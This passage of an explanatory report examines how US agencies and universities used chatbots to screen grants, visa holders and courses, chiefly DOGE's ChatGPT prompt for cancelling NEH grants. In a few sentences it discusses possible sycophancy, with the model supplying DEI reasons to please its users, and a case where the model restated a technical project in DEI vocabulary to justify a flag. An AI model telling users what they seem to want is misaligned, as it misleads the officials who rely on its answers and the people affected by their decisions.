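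The prompt did not define "DEI", but Fox testified that he considered a grant DEI if it focused on any particular ethnicity, culture, gender, race or religion. He agreed that this covered a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black people in Louisiana after the Civil War, and said he would also have marked a project on anti-white violence in the same period as DEI. The plaintiffs found no case in which ChatGPT had flagged a grant because it concerned a white, male or heterosexual group, though this may partly be because few applicants describe their subjects in those terms. Fox could have added his definition to the prompt in one line, and McDonald could then have read it and objected.

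Like the two officials, the model had only a short description of each project. Asked whether the descriptions were exhaustive, Cavanaugh called them "thorough". Most projects lasted a year or more, and each description was a few sentences written for another purpose.

Next, the model had to "respond factually in less than 120 characters". But there is no fact to look up about whether a history of plastics relates to an undefined term. The word "factually" may have encouraged flat statements without qualifiers such as "arguably", which would make the answers look more certain than they were. The length limit, about twenty words, leaves room for one reason in favour of a label and none against it. The model sometimes exceeded this limit, as in its 136-character sentence on the Colfax documentary.

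The answer also had to begin with "Yes." or "No.", which left no option for descriptions too short to judge. A language model produces text from beginning to end, so the label came before the explanation, and the explanation could only justify it. Fox could have asked for the reasons first, or for the words in the description that supported the label, which would have made weak answers easier to spot. The experiments on prompt wording discussed later address how much such changes help.

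Finally, the prompt forbids the phrases "this initiative" and "this description", which has no bearing on accuracy. The ban suggests that Fox had seen a batch of earlier answers, found them repetitive and edited the prompt so that new ones would read better in the column that McDonald was going to see. If so, he changed the prompt to improve the style of the answers but still did not define DEI.

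A second version of the prompt, in another tab of Fox's file, asks whether a grant "involves" DEI and tells the model to answer from the perspective of "someone looking to identify DEI grants". This wording is relevant to a suggestion in McMahon's opinion. She wrote that it would hardly be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred from DOGE's repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and had supplied them to satisfy the demand.

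She offered this as a possibility, and no one tested it. Language models do tend to agree with what a user seems to want, which researchers call sycophancy. Her point about repeated requests is weaker. A spreadsheet function normally sends each row to the model separately, with no memory of the others, so the model would have had no series of requests to infer anything from. The second prompt is better evidence for her explanation because it states what the user is looking for. However, the model seems to have answered no several hundred times, so it was not simply agreeing.

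### Four flagged grants

One of the flagged projects aimed to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses that are not part of the Hebrew Bible, such as the Book of Jubilees. The writings survive in damaged fragments, and the work was largely to photograph these in many wavelengths of light and reconstruct the text. ChatGPT's reason for the flag was that the project would give insight into Jewish thought of two thousand years ago. The flag is correct under Fox's definition, because the writings belong to a particular religion and culture. However, Plato's works also belong to a particular culture, and a criterion that covers both would include most of the study of the ancient world. The project has nothing to do with DEI if the term instead means programmes that treat people differently according to their group.

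Classifying the history of plastics as DEI is an error under any of the definitions in the case. The book, *How the City Became Plastic*, is about how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building codes and waste rules between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered yes and added a summary of the project and the tag "#DEI". The summary does not mention any group of people. The prompt did not ask about environmental justice, the other category in the president's order, and the answer does not mention it, though a determined reader might connect it with waste. The answer also breaks two of Fox's instructions. It is too long, at 178 characters, and it begins its explanation with the forbidden words "This description". Someone checking the answers would have had good reason to question this one.

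The third project was a study of the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. It documented surveillance, detention and restrictions on language and religion. McMahon inferred that ChatGPT flagged it because it concerned a threatened ethnic and religious group, and she found this hard to reconcile with American policy, since the first Trump administration had condemned China's treatment of the Uyghurs. A better classifier would not have helped, because the study is plainly DEI on Fox's definition and the prompt did not instruct the model to check whether the government objected to the work. An official who saw the flag might have noticed that the administration agreed with the researcher.

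The last example is a proposal to digitise flap books, old anatomy books with layers of paper that readers lift to see the organs beneath. An ordinary scan flattens the layers, so the University of Minnesota's medical history library wanted to test a way of keeping them movable on screen. ChatGPT's rationale was that the project addressed a gap in current practice, "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". The gap was in the kinds of book libraries can scan, whereas "inclusivity" normally refers to people. McDonald testified that the rationale mischaracterised the grant.

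The flap-book error resembles the mint plants entry on the Senate's list, where the search matched "diversify" in its botanical sense. But a keyword search can only match words in the text, and the phrase about inclusivity seems to have come from the model, which restated a technical problem in DEI vocabulary and then used the restatement as a reason. Someone who read only the rationale could not have known that the proposal was about paper flaps.

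Press coverage added more cases. Fortune (2026) led with a museum's $350,000 grant for heating and cooling equipment. All these cases come from journalists, the plaintiffs' lawyers or a judge who ruled for the plaintiffs, so they are weak evidence of how often ChatGPT made such mistakes. McDonald's testimony has the same limitation, because the plaintiffs' lawyers chose the grants they showed him.

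### Who flagged what

By Monday 17 March Fox had merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings. The merged spreadsheet marked 1,057 grants as "Yes" for DEI. People have mistakenly attributed all 1,057 to ChatGPT.

| Number of grants | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,162 | Grants that staff rated N/A, whose descriptions Fox put to ChatGPT |
| 1,057 | Grants marked "Yes" after Fox combined staff ratings with ChatGPT's answers |
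| About 400 to 440 | Grants that neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged |
| About 1,477 | Grants on DOGE's "to cancel" lists |
| About 40 | Biden-era grants that DOGE spared |

The 1,057 include grants that staff had flagged and Fox never put to ChatGPT. Those grants are not among the 1,162, so dividing the first number by the second does not give the share of grants that ChatGPT flagged. Some accounts nevertheless present the result, 91%, as that share. Particle.news' *Court Filings Show DOGE Used ChatGPT to Purge NEH Grants*, for example, refers to 1,057 of 1,163 proposals. (The extra one is probably a misreading of the spreadsheet, where the 1,162 descriptions fill rows 2 to 1163.)

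The number of unflagged grants gives a rough estimate of the share that ChatGPT itself flagged. The plaintiffs say that DOGE later reviewed about 400 grants that neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. In an email of 31 March, Fox put the number of N/A grants still to be reviewed at about 440. If these were the grants to which ChatGPT answered no, it answered yes to the other 720 to 760, or between 62% and 66%. Staff would then have flagged the remaining 300 or so to 340 of the 1,057 flagged grants, which fits a portfolio of about 1,500.

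So ChatGPT probably contradicted the staff on nearly two out of three grants that they had cleared. Measured against the staff ratings, its specificity was between 34% and 38%. Part of this disagreement comes from the question, since staff had rated whether a grant promoted DEI, while Fox asked ChatGPT whether it related to DEI at all. A careful human reader who took Fox's wording literally might also have flagged hundreds of grants.

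The 97% figure that people also often attribute to ChatGPT is the share of grants that DOGE decided to cancel, about 1,477 out of 1,517. It includes the several hundred grants that neither people nor software had marked as DEI. The final number of cancellations was slightly lower, at more than 1,400. McMahon put their value at over $100 million, while DOGE claimed $163 million in savings in its post on X.

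### What McDonald could change

On 31 March Fox sent McDonald and Wolfson the roughly 440 remaining grants to review for "DEI or wasteful spend". The "wasteful spend" category came from another executive order, dated 26 February, in which Trump told agencies to review all their grants and end some to save money or advance his policies. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE treated a Biden-era grant without a DEI flag as wasteful unless it was aligned with the administration. A "no" from ChatGPT therefore did not by itself protect such a grant from cancellation.

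According to the plaintiffs' statement of facts, McDonald and Wolfson could not save any grant marked as DEI. Among the rest, they could recommend sparing only those about the American Revolution or those whose cancellation "would not reflect well" on the administration. The grants that survived were mostly editions of historical papers, such as those of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein.

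Fox pressed McDonald for a quick answer, sending several messages within about an hour that day. In one, he wrote that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that no such pressure had come from the White House or the budget office and called the line a "time pressure tactic". Fox still maintained that the line referred to general pressure to free up money and comply with the orders.

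McDonald replied on 1 April that the projects his staff had marked N/A were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI", and that DOGE should let a grant continue wherever the "DEI Rationale" made clear that it had no DEI component. Taken literally, this was a request to accept ChatGPT's own "no" answers, although McDonald did not know that a chatbot had written them. He testified that some rationales had seemed too weak to show that a grant involved DEI. He also said that he did not consider ChatGPT a suitable way to identify grants for cancellation.

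In the same email, McDonald told Fox, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation, and on 2 April Fox sent out most of the cancellation notices. The next day he reported that 1,208 of the 1,220 notices to organisations had arrived. DOGE had typed McDonald's name on the notices.

### The government's account

The government argued in the lawsuit that McDonald made the final decisions and that DOGE was helping the NEH carry out the president's orders. Fox testified at length to the same effect. He said McDonald had asked for help, NEH staff had already been reviewing grants for about a month, and the sixty-day deadline was close. He and Cavanaugh reviewed the N/A grants a second time because McDonald and Wolfson wanted them to. The first spreadsheet he sent back had a column for McDonald and Wolfson to enter their own decisions.

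In this account, ChatGPT played a minor role. Fox said he read every description himself and used the model to extract phrases that might connect a grant to DEI, so that McDonald and Wolfson would not have to call him about each one. He then edited the text. He called his use of ChatGPT an "intermediary step" and said repeatedly that it was not the deciding factor. He gave the same answer when the plaintiffs' lawyer asked what he had done to keep ChatGPT from discriminating by sex.

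Fox could have read every description, as he claimed. At a minute each, 1,162 short descriptions would take about 19 hours, and he and Cavanaugh had a weekend. But the prompt calls for a verdict rather than phrases from the description. Fox also said the model matched the descriptions against explanations of DEI in the executive orders, but Order 14151, the one about DEI, contains no such explanation. He said he had edited every rationale, while the plaintiffs say the final spreadsheet repeated ChatGPT's sentences word for word. Asked why he had needed a language model if he had already read the descriptions, Fox eventually answered, "I don't know why."

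McMahon did not accept the description of ChatGPT as a mere intermediary, as the SDNY Blog, which covers the New York federal court, also noted. She found that Fox had included ChatGPT's rationales in the lists that DOGE used to select grants, and that DOGE had made the decisions. The lack of an example of a grant that DOGE kept against ChatGPT's answer strongly supports her view. Fox came closest to giving one when he recalled that he and Cavanaugh had moved a few veterans' projects focused on a particular race out of the DEI group because they considered help for veterans "pro-America", but he did not name any of the projects.

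### Whether the answers mattered

Fox was probably right that ChatGPT's answers changed the outcome for few grants, though this does not help the government much. DOGE spared about 40 of the 400 to 440 grants that neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, roughly one in ten. If the model had answered no every time and DOGE had still spared one in ten of the unflagged grants, DOGE would have spared about 110 of the 1,162 N/A grants and cancelled the rest as wasteful. On this rough calculation, about 70 projects lost their funding because of the yes answers, fewer than one in twenty of the grants on the cancellation lists.

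The plan to cut grants came before their classification. Cavanaugh had listed the unspent Biden-era money on 12 March, and Fox defended the cancellations mainly as a way to reduce a $2 trillion deficit. He regarded humanities grants as "noncritical" spending compared with food stamps or medical care. When the plaintiffs' lawyer asked what was wrong with promoting a language centre in Alaska, one of the flagged projects, Fox first called it wasteful and returned to DEI only when the lawyer reminded him of the rationale on the spreadsheet. An official with this view of the humanities has no need to classify grants by topic. Wolfson seems to have reached a similar conclusion. Shortly after the notices went out, he texted McDonald that DOGE had cut grants unrelated to DEI, and McDonald answered with a thumbs-up.

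On this evidence, ChatGPT mostly supplied reasons for cuts that DOGE already wanted. The letters to grantees did not repeat these reasons, so they were meant for the two NEH officials, McDonald and Wolfson, and had some effect on them. Once ChatGPT had answered "yes" for a grant, the officials could no longer argue for keeping it, and a sentence whose origin they did not know replaced their own staff's judgment.

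The estimate of 70 may therefore be too low, because it assumes that DOGE would have been just as strict with a list nearly three times as long. Without ChatGPT's answers, McDonald could have pointed out that nobody had found any DEI in three-quarters of the agency's grants, and DOGE would have had wastefulness as its only reason for cutting them. But he had already made much the same argument for the remaining 440, and it saved about 40.

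## Screening of child welfare grants and of visa holders' speech

The lawsuit over the humanities grants made DOGE's prompt, spreadsheets and emails public. The public knows much less about two other federal programmes that began at about the same time. The health department has disclosed that it uses AI to screen child welfare grants, but has said very little about how. The State Department reviewed foreign students' speech, and a trial revealed how its officials chose their targets, but the claim that AI helped them rests on press reports.

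### The tools at the Administration for Children and Families

The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), funds foster care, adoption services and preschools for poor families. HHS's 2025 inventory of its AI uses, published in January 2026, lists two ACF tools that look for conflicts with President Trump's orders on DEI, one in grants and one in federal job descriptions. According to FedScoop's *HHS's reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff 'shortage'*, both tools were already in operation. ACF named Palantir, a data-analysis company known for its work for the military and immigration enforcement, as the vendor, and listed the benefit as "increased efficiency of review, with reduced administrative burden on staff".

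The magazine WIRED reported on the entries in February 2026. It dated the screening to March 2025 and named a second supplier, Credal AI. According to The Story Exchange, a news site that summarised the report, the screening covers "existing grants and new grant applications". A new applicant who learns of the screening can reword a proposal, while an existing grantee may already have hired staff. In both cases the software only flags items, and ACF staff then do what the department calls a "final review".

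In February 2025, a month before ACF's screening reportedly began, the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing and technology for other agencies, issued a guide to policy reviews. Democracy Forward, a legal group that obtained a copy, quotes an instruction to use AI on all new documents and "categorize them based on the documents' content and the administration's priorities". ACF's screening fits that description, though there is no public evidence that the guide prompted it.

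ACF has not explained how the Palantir tool classifies a grant, but it probably works like another Palantir tool the agency listed in 2024, which extracts details from border officials' notes about children separated from their parents. HHS's *Structuring and Validating Completeness of Case Data Information* describes that tool's method as "prompting secure commercially-available LLMs" (large language models). If the grant tool works the same way, it has a prompt, which may or may not define DEI. ACF promised a "final review" by staff for both tools, but the two reviews would be very different tasks. A reviewer of the separation notes checks whether a required detail is missing, which has a right answer.

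More is public about Credal's product than about this use of it. HHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a platform on which ACF employees build their own assistants, called agents, on top of language models. One example is an agent that helps to manage grants and can access applications. The assessment does not mention screening for DEI, but it is about personal data, so it might not mention such screening even if it took place. HigherGov's *HHS, ACF Tech GenAI Platform* (2025), a contract record, lists an award of $500,326 to Credal on 16 September 2025, six months after the screening reportedly started, so Credal either joined later or had an earlier arrangement. Since employees can build their own agents, ACF may have more than one prompt in use, and so more than one working definition of DEI.

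ACF has not published the prompts or its definitions of DEI and "gender ideology". It also has not said how many items the software has flagged, how many of those items staff have cleared, or how many grants it refused or ended after a flag. The Story Exchange mentions that The Trevor Project, which runs a crisis line for LGBTQ young people, lost federal money under the orders, but that does not show that ACF's software flagged it. Without a confirmed case, outsiders cannot tell whether the tool makes mistakes like those over the flap books or the mint plants.

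The nearest evidence of how ACF interprets DEI comes from Head Start, its preschool programme. Education Week (2026) reported that officials told a director in Wisconsin to remove "race", "belonging" and "pregnant people" from her grant application. They later sent her a list of nearly 200 words to avoid, including "Black", "disability" and "women". HHS told a court there was no "credible threat of enforcement", which Democratic senators disputed (Office of Senator Murray, *Letter to Sec. Kennedy Jr. RE Head Start Banned Words*, 2025). A federal judge blocked the restrictions in January 2026. No public document connects this list with the AI tools. But a reviewer who shared the view of DEI behind the list would uphold a flag on almost any application to run a preschool, since it is hard to describe the children and parents without the listed words.

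A reasonable defence of the screening is that staff have to carry out executive orders somehow, and if software reads every application, the result does not depend on which official opens the file. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, criticise the government for disclosing so little, but accept that agencies could run such a system responsibly. They think opponents of the HHS tool mainly object to the policy it enforces. They may be right, but without the prompt or any results, one can't tell whether the tool enforces the policy correctly.

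### What an inventory entry leaves out

The US government tells the public about its AI mainly through the inventories. For 2025, 56 agencies reported 3,611 uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies fill in a standard form, set out in the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). They report what problem the AI should solve, what benefits they expect, what the system produces, who supplied it, and what data they used to train or evaluate it.

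The inventory does not require agencies to report prompts, definitions of categories, the share of items flagged, or how often staff overrule a flag. ACF could therefore answer every question fully and honestly without disclosing anything about what counts as DEI. Agencies also leave many fields blank. During the Biden administration, GAO, the audit office of Congress, told fifteen agencies to bring their inventories up to standard.

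The form has further questions for uses that an agency labels "high-impact", such as whether the agency has tested the system, assessed its effects, arranged an independent review, and given affected people a way to appeal. The label applies when the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reported that HHS had given the label to only two of nearly 450 uses. These do not include the grant screen; they are a planned identity check on adults who want to take in unaccompanied migrant children and a system for Medicare and Medicaid's administrators.

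When HHS left the label off two other ACF tools, it said that their outputs were not a principal basis for any decision. It could say the same of the grant screen, because staff make the final decisions. Whether that is true depends on how much weight staff give the flags. Testing and monitoring would help determine this, but HHS does not have to do either once it decides that the flags are not a principal basis.

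Labeling a use high-impact does not ensure that the agency reports an appeal process for it. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a private register built from the government's file, lists 445 high-impact uses. Agencies reported an established appeal process for 16 of them and one in progress for 78, said the question did not apply to 34, and gave no answer for the remaining 317. An agency that left the field blank may still have an appeal process, but a person could not find it in the inventory.

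The form also misses short-lived projects. Agencies must list uses that are in development, on trial, in operation or retired, and a use counts as retired only if it was in the previous year's inventory and the agency has since dropped it. Fox ran his prompt in March 2025, between two inventories. Unless the NEH kept using it, the prompt would fit none of the four categories, even though DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants within weeks of that review.

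Some of the missing information may not be kept for long. HHS keeps employees' Credal prompts for a set period for audits and restricts access to them. In its April 2026 update, it removed a statement that it kept the platform's audit logs permanently. If staff used Credal to screen grants, those logs may hold the only exact record of what ACF meant by DEI on a given day. A lack of similar records had already hampered TIGTA's auditors at the IRS.

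### "Catch and Revoke": the software and the court record

On 6 March 2025 the news site Axios, citing State Department officials, reported that the department would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders and would cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. The effort was reportedly called "Catch and Revoke".

Court records confirm the programme's name and aim. They include State Department guidance explaining that, under "Catch-And-Revoke", student visa holders who have supported terrorists have their visas "instantly revoked". The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) sued over the programme with a group of Middle East scholars. Its *Plaintiffs-Appellees'/Cross-Appellants' Principal and Response Brief* (2026) quotes this guidance and cites another document on social media screening. But neither the brief's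 account of how officials selected people nor the courts' findings on that point describe an AI tool. The claim that a language model picked out the students rests only on press reports. The AI inventory could not settle the question, because agencies may leave out AI that is part of a national security system.

The screening described in the court record relied on people and a website. Judge William Young heard the case, *AAUP v. Rubio*, in Boston in July 2025, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (2026) sets out his main findings. In March 2025 leaders of Homeland Security Investigations, an arm of the immigration enforcement agency ICE, told their intelligence office to look into about 5,000 people. At least three-quarters of the leads came from Canary Mission, an anonymous site that profiles students and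 professors whom it accuses of promoting hatred of the US, Israel and Jews. A "Tiger Team" wrote reports on fewer than 5% of the names, roughly 200 people according to the AAUP.

The reports then went to a senior investigator, Andre Watson, who could refer the person to the State Department. John Armstrong, the top visa official there, could revoke a student's visa himself. For permanent residents, he wrote a recommendation to Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State.

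Trump's orders of January 2025 used phrases such as "support designated foreign terrorists" and told agencies to combat antisemitism. Peter Hatch, who ran the intelligence office's part of the work, received no definition of "supporting terrorist organizations". Armstrong received no guidance on antisemitism either, and testified that there was a "common understanding in our culture" of what it is. His own department's web page on antisemitism says that criticism of Israel similar to that made of other countries is not antisemitic. According to the AAUP, Armstrong nevertheless regarded calling Israel an "apartheid state", or calling for universities to divest from it, as possible grounds for deportation. Fox's prompt also left DEI undefined, and in both cases the person applying the term relied on a personal interpretation.

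The clearest disputed case is that of Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University. The file against her contained a Canary Mission profile and an article she co-wrote for the student newspaper criticising the university's response to divestment resolutions. The referral also suggested a link to a suspended student group, although it alleged no direct connection. The State Department memo that recommended revoking her visa acknowledged that Homeland Security had not provided "any evidence" of antisemitic activity or of public support for a terrorist organisation. Armstrong wrote "actions, not words" in the margin and approved the revocation.

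The case against Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident and recent Columbia University graduate, also drew on Canary Mission and his leading role in campus protests. Rubio and other officials acknowledged that the reports on the students whose cases the court examined were not based on violence or material support for terrorists.

### The government's defence and the rulings

The statutes give the government's position some support. Rubio may revoke a visa "at any time, in his discretion", which Armstrong took to mean for any reason. A separate provision lets the Secretary have a foreigner deported for lawful statements if the Secretary personally determines that the person's presence would compromise a compelling foreign policy interest. It is hard to show that a flag under this provision was wrong, because the criterion is the Secretary's own judgment. A narrower ground covers people who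 endorse terrorist activity, and an official applying it would at least have to identify an endorsement.

Officials argued publicly that visa holders are guests. After Young's January order, Homeland Security spokeswoman Tricia McLaughlin told reporters that the US had no obligation to admit terrorist sympathisers or let them stay, Legal Reader reported. She accused foreigners of hiding behind the First Amendment to advocate antisemitic violence. The government would have a much stronger case if the students had advocated such violence, but according to the memo on Öztürk, officials had no evidence that she had.

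Young ruled on 30 September 2025 that the programme violated the First Amendment and was arbitrary under the law governing agency decisions. He found that officials had meant to silence many people by publicly punishing a few. At a hearing in January 2026 he spoke of a "breathtaking" conspiracy by cabinet secretaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Noem, Rubio Slammed for 'Breathtaking' Free Speech Plot* (2026). A week later he declared the policy unlawful and set it aside. He refused the injunction the professors had requested and instead ordered a "remedial sanction" to protect some of their members from retaliation.

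Both sides appealed. Lawyers for the professors argued that their clients still needed an injunction because the administration denied that the policy existed (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Knight Institute Urges Appeals Court to Uphold Ruling Invalidating Trump Policy*). The appeal was still at the briefing stage in August 2026, when the ACLU filed a brief supporting the professors (ACLU, *AAUP v. Rubio*, 2026).

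On 28 August the California court went further in a suit by Stanford University's student newspaper and an anonymous former student. Young had ruled on the policy, but this court ruled on the statutes behind it, holding the deportation and revocation provisions unconstitutional when the government applies them to protected speech. The government's lawyers told the court they did not dispute Young's findings of fact, so the court could rule on the criterion without deciding how accurately officials had applied it.

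### Money and legal status

If ACF wrongly flags a grant, a charity may lose its funding, its staff their jobs, and families a service. These are serious losses, but a court can order an agency to restore the money, as happened with the University of California's researchers. ACF also decides on many grants before money is paid, and a government has more freedom to choose what it funds than to punish people for their opinions.

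Flagging a student can lead to arrest. Immigration officers detained Khalil, Öztürk and another student activist, Mohsen Mahdawi, before any court had ruled on whether their speech was a lawful reason to deport them. A later ruling can restore a visa but cannot undo time in detention or an interrupted degree. Some officials compare a visa to a guest's invitation. Much like the argument about grants, this implies that the government may withdraw a favour it never had to give. The comparison is weak for someone who already lives in the country, particularly a permanent resident.

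The programme also affected people against whom the government had taken no action, and a count of false positives would not include them. Noncitizens at *The Stanford Daily* left the paper, turned down assignments on Gaza, or asked the editors to take down old articles. The anonymous plaintiff, who had a Canary Mission profile, stopped going to protests and closed her main social media account. By the time of the trial, her only public sign of support for Palestinians was a pair of watermelon earrings, which she could easily take off.

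Grant applicants can also censor themselves, as the Head Start director had to consider doing, but they are deciding how to describe a project, whereas the students stopped expressing political opinions altogether.

### What the final review is worth

HHS presents the final review as its main safeguard against wrong flags. If staff review only what the software has flagged, they can clear false positives but will not find the grants it missed. How many false positives they clear depends on whether they read the application or only the flag, and on whether they have a definition to check it against.

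An outsider would want to know how often staff disagree with the software. If staff cleared 50 of every 100 flagged grants, outsiders would know that the staff were reading critically and that the software was poor. If they cleared only 2, the software might be very accurate, or the staff might be approving its flags without reading the files. To find out which, someone would have to read a sample of grants without seeing the flags. TIGTA's auditors did something close to this when they read the IRS's held files themselves.

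A single reversal rate would be misleading for the visa programme. Investigators wrote no report on more than 95% of the names they received. Hatch testified that his office would normally write a report on everybody it reviewed, but had limited its reports to protesters because the list was so long. The low share is therefore weak evidence of how strict the review was or how accurately Canary Mission had described people. At the next stage, Watson approved every referral he received, and Young found that officials had approved almost all the names that reached them. Young called the process "essentially frictionless", although he credited the subordinates with good intentions and professionalism.

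The memo on Öztürk is the most telling document on this point because a reviewer looked for evidence and recorded its absence. Armstrong revoked the visa anyway, so a tally of outcomes would count the case as one in which the reviewers agreed with the referral. The reviewer's objection is visible only in the memo itself. ACF's reviewers may be more independent or have a clearer definition to work from. HHS could provide some evidence either way by publishing the prompt, the number of flags and the number that staff cleared, without naming any applicants.

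## University courses in Texas and school library books in Iowa

Public universities in Texas and a school district in Iowa have also used chatbots to apply political criteria, the universities to their courses and the district to its library books. Reporters obtained internal emails in the Texas case, and the administrator responsible in Iowa explained her method publicly. These disclosures show what happened when someone reworded the question to the chatbot, which HHS has not disclosed about its grant screen.

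### A different count each time

In the summer of 2025, a student at Texas A&M University secretly recorded herself confronting her instructor, Melissa McCoul, during a lesson on gender identity in a children's literature class. A Republican legislator posted the video that September. The university fired McCoul, and its president resigned days later. The regents, whom the governor appoints to run the Texas A&M System's 12 universities, called for an audit of every course. Officials said that the lesson had not matched the course's catalogue description and that students should know what they were signing up for.

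Korry Castillo, the system's chief strategy officer, was helping to carry out the audit. On 25 September she tested an AI tool by asking it how many courses at one of the regional universities discussed feminism. The number changed each time she reworded the question, according to emails that The Texas Tribune obtained. She told colleagues that either the tool was learning from her earlier queries or they needed to "fine tune" their requests. Mark Schultz, the deputy chief information officer, warned of "an inherent risk of inaccuracy", which training could reduce but probably not eliminate.

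Castillo's first explanation is unlikely because a chatbot doesn't normally retrain itself on one user's questions, although earlier messages in a conversation can affect later answers. Her second is more plausible, but it assumes there was a right number. Whether a course "discusses" feminism depends on whether one week's reading is enough, and each rewording may have changed how much reading counted. The chatbot may also have missed some courses. A chatbot connected to a large collection of documents often retrieves only the passages that best match the question, so a new wording can bring up different syllabi. It is unclear from the emails whether A&M's tool, which used OpenAI's services, worked this way. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the Tribune that such systems only predict the likely next word, but that is also true when they give good answers.

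Fox's spreadsheet at the NEH, despite its other faults, held a separate answer for each grant. With one answer per course, Castillo could have compared two runs, found the courses whose answers had changed, and read their syllabi. Instead she had totals that disagreed, and the published emails mention no hand count that would show which total was closest to correct.

### Search terms by telephone

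In November James Hallmark, the system's vice chancellor for academic affairs, told the regents that "AI-assisted tools" would examine courses under "consistent, evidence-based criteria". Chris Bryan, a spokesman, said that people, not software, would make any decisions. The case for consistency is sensible, because twelve universities with thousands of lecturers will describe similar courses in different ways, and a single procedure could treat those courses alike.

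Castillo told colleagues to prepare for about 20 employees to make hundreds of queries each semester. If rewording a question changes the count, 20 people typing their own questions may apply 20 versions of the criterion. A shared list of search terms would help, and Castillo planned to share terms with staff, but in person or by phone rather than by email. She may have had an ordinary reason, for example because the terms were still changing. But without a written record, A&M could not later prove that everyone had searched for the same thing. The A&M system did not give the Tribune its list of terms.

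Bryan said that staff were testing the "accuracy, relevance and repeatability" of the prompts and that people were reviewing the results. Those are the right things to test, but the university system does not appear to have published any findings. Martin Peterson, a philosopher at Texas A&M who studies the ethics of technology, said that the system had also not consulted the university's AI council. He opposed the audit in general but was "a little more open" to using a tool of this kind if the university did the necessary research first.

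### What a syllabus can show

The regents adopted two rules on 13 November 2025, according to Duke Law's database of campus speech disputes. One bars courses from advocating "race or gender ideology", or any topic related to sexual orientation or gender identity, unless the university's president approves. The other requires professors to follow an approved syllabus. The regents defined race ideology as, roughly, teaching that shames a race or ethnicity, assigns guilt by ancestry, or promotes activism instead of academic study. They defined gender ideology as the idea that a person's self-assessed gender identity replaces biological sex or is more legitimate. In December the regents restricted approvals to certain non-core and graduate courses with a "necessary educational purpose", a phrase officials had still not defined at the end of January (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

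These definitions are much fuller than anything in Trump's order on DEI, but applying them depends on what "advocate" means. The last part of the rule is also hard to follow because nobody can advocate a topic, and a cautious professor would read it as a ban on bringing the topic up.

A syllabus lists readings, dates and assignments. An official or a language model can compare it directly with the course's catalogue description, so it is good evidence for the audit's original purpose, which was to check whether the course matches that description. It is poor evidence of advocacy, because the syllabus of a professor who assigns an essay to criticize it will look the same as that of a colleague who agrees with it. T. Philip Nichols, who studies technology in education at Baylor University, told the Tribune that asking a chatbot whether a syllabus mentions a topic "tells you nothing about how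 it's talked about".

A course title contains even less information. In The College Fix's *Texas conservatives defend decision for DEI audit*, Sherry Sylvester of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued for audits by comparing course titles at the University of Texas at Austin. More than 400 contained "gender", and fewer than 20 contained "Constitution" or "Lincoln". She could fairly say that the 400 courses reflect the faculty's interests, but students also learn about the Constitution in courses with titles like "American Government", and a course with "gender" in its title may be about wages or medieval law.

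Officials at A&M twice ran into the limits of judging a course by its syllabus in January 2026. They told Peterson, the same philosopher, to remove readings by Plato from a core course or teach something else, and he replaced them with lectures on free speech and academic freedom. The university responded that students could still study Plato in at least a dozen other classes. That answers the complaint that A&M had banned Plato, but it doesn't explain how a reading list showed that Peterson would advocate anything.

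The second case was a graduate course on ethics in public policy taught by Leonard Bright. The dean, John Sherman, asked when the course would deal with race, gender or sexuality. He cancelled the course three days into the semester, saying that Bright had declined to provide the information. According to PEN America, a writers' group that campaigns against censorship, Bright says he replied that these issues ran through every reading and case study. Sherman was right that he needed more than a syllabus, but he could not have learned even from a complete schedule of topics whether Bright meant to argue for a position or lead a discussion.

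### What Texas A&M cut

That month, Texas A&M University (2026) announced that it had examined about 5,400 syllabi in its first review and cancelled six courses, or 0.11%. The president had granted 48 of the 54 requests for an exception that reached him. Supporters can cite these figures as evidence of restraint, and the cancellation rate is far below the 97% of grants that DOGE cancelled at the NEH.

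Cancellations were the smaller part of the effect, as faculty and department heads had also changed hundreds of syllabi to comply. Texas Standard's *About 200 Texas A&M courses could change due to new restrictions* described emails showing that, days before the semester began, administrators had renumbered some courses so that they no longer earned core credit. The university also started to close its women's and gender studies programmes, citing the new rules and low enrolment. Official counts can miss many of the changes to courses. At Texas Tech, a separate system with similar restrictions, administrators said that they had recommended changes to fewer than 60 courses, while a faculty survey reported by The Texas Tribune (2026) found 277 affected, many changed by professors on their own initiative.

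A&M's announcement does not mention AI, and no public record connects Castillo's tool with any cancelled course. Bryan's promise that people would decide may therefore have held. If staff did examine all 5,400 syllabi, a screening tool would have been of little use, because its main purpose is to determine which files go unread.

A larger cut followed in September 2026 under a different law. Senate Bill 37 requires regents to check that core courses, which count towards every student's general education, are "foundational". Texas A&M University System's *Texas A&M System Regents Approve Core Curricula After Comprehensive Review* lists 1,254 course entries kept, 26 added and 350 removed. Some courses have several entries, and The Texas Tribune (2026) put the number of removed classes at more than 200, including 78 at the main campus. Universities may still offer these classes outside the core.

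The courses removed at the main campus include "LGBTQ literatures", "women writers", "climate change" and "Bible as literature". Bright called the choice political, while the regents' chairman, Robert Albritton, said that "not every worthwhile course has to be a core course". The number of courses on race and gender fits Bright's account, though the removal of the Bible course fits Albritton's better. Bryan said that each university had reviewed its courses one by one, but he did not explain why it had chosen any of them or who had reviewed them, so outsiders cannot determine whether the choice was political.

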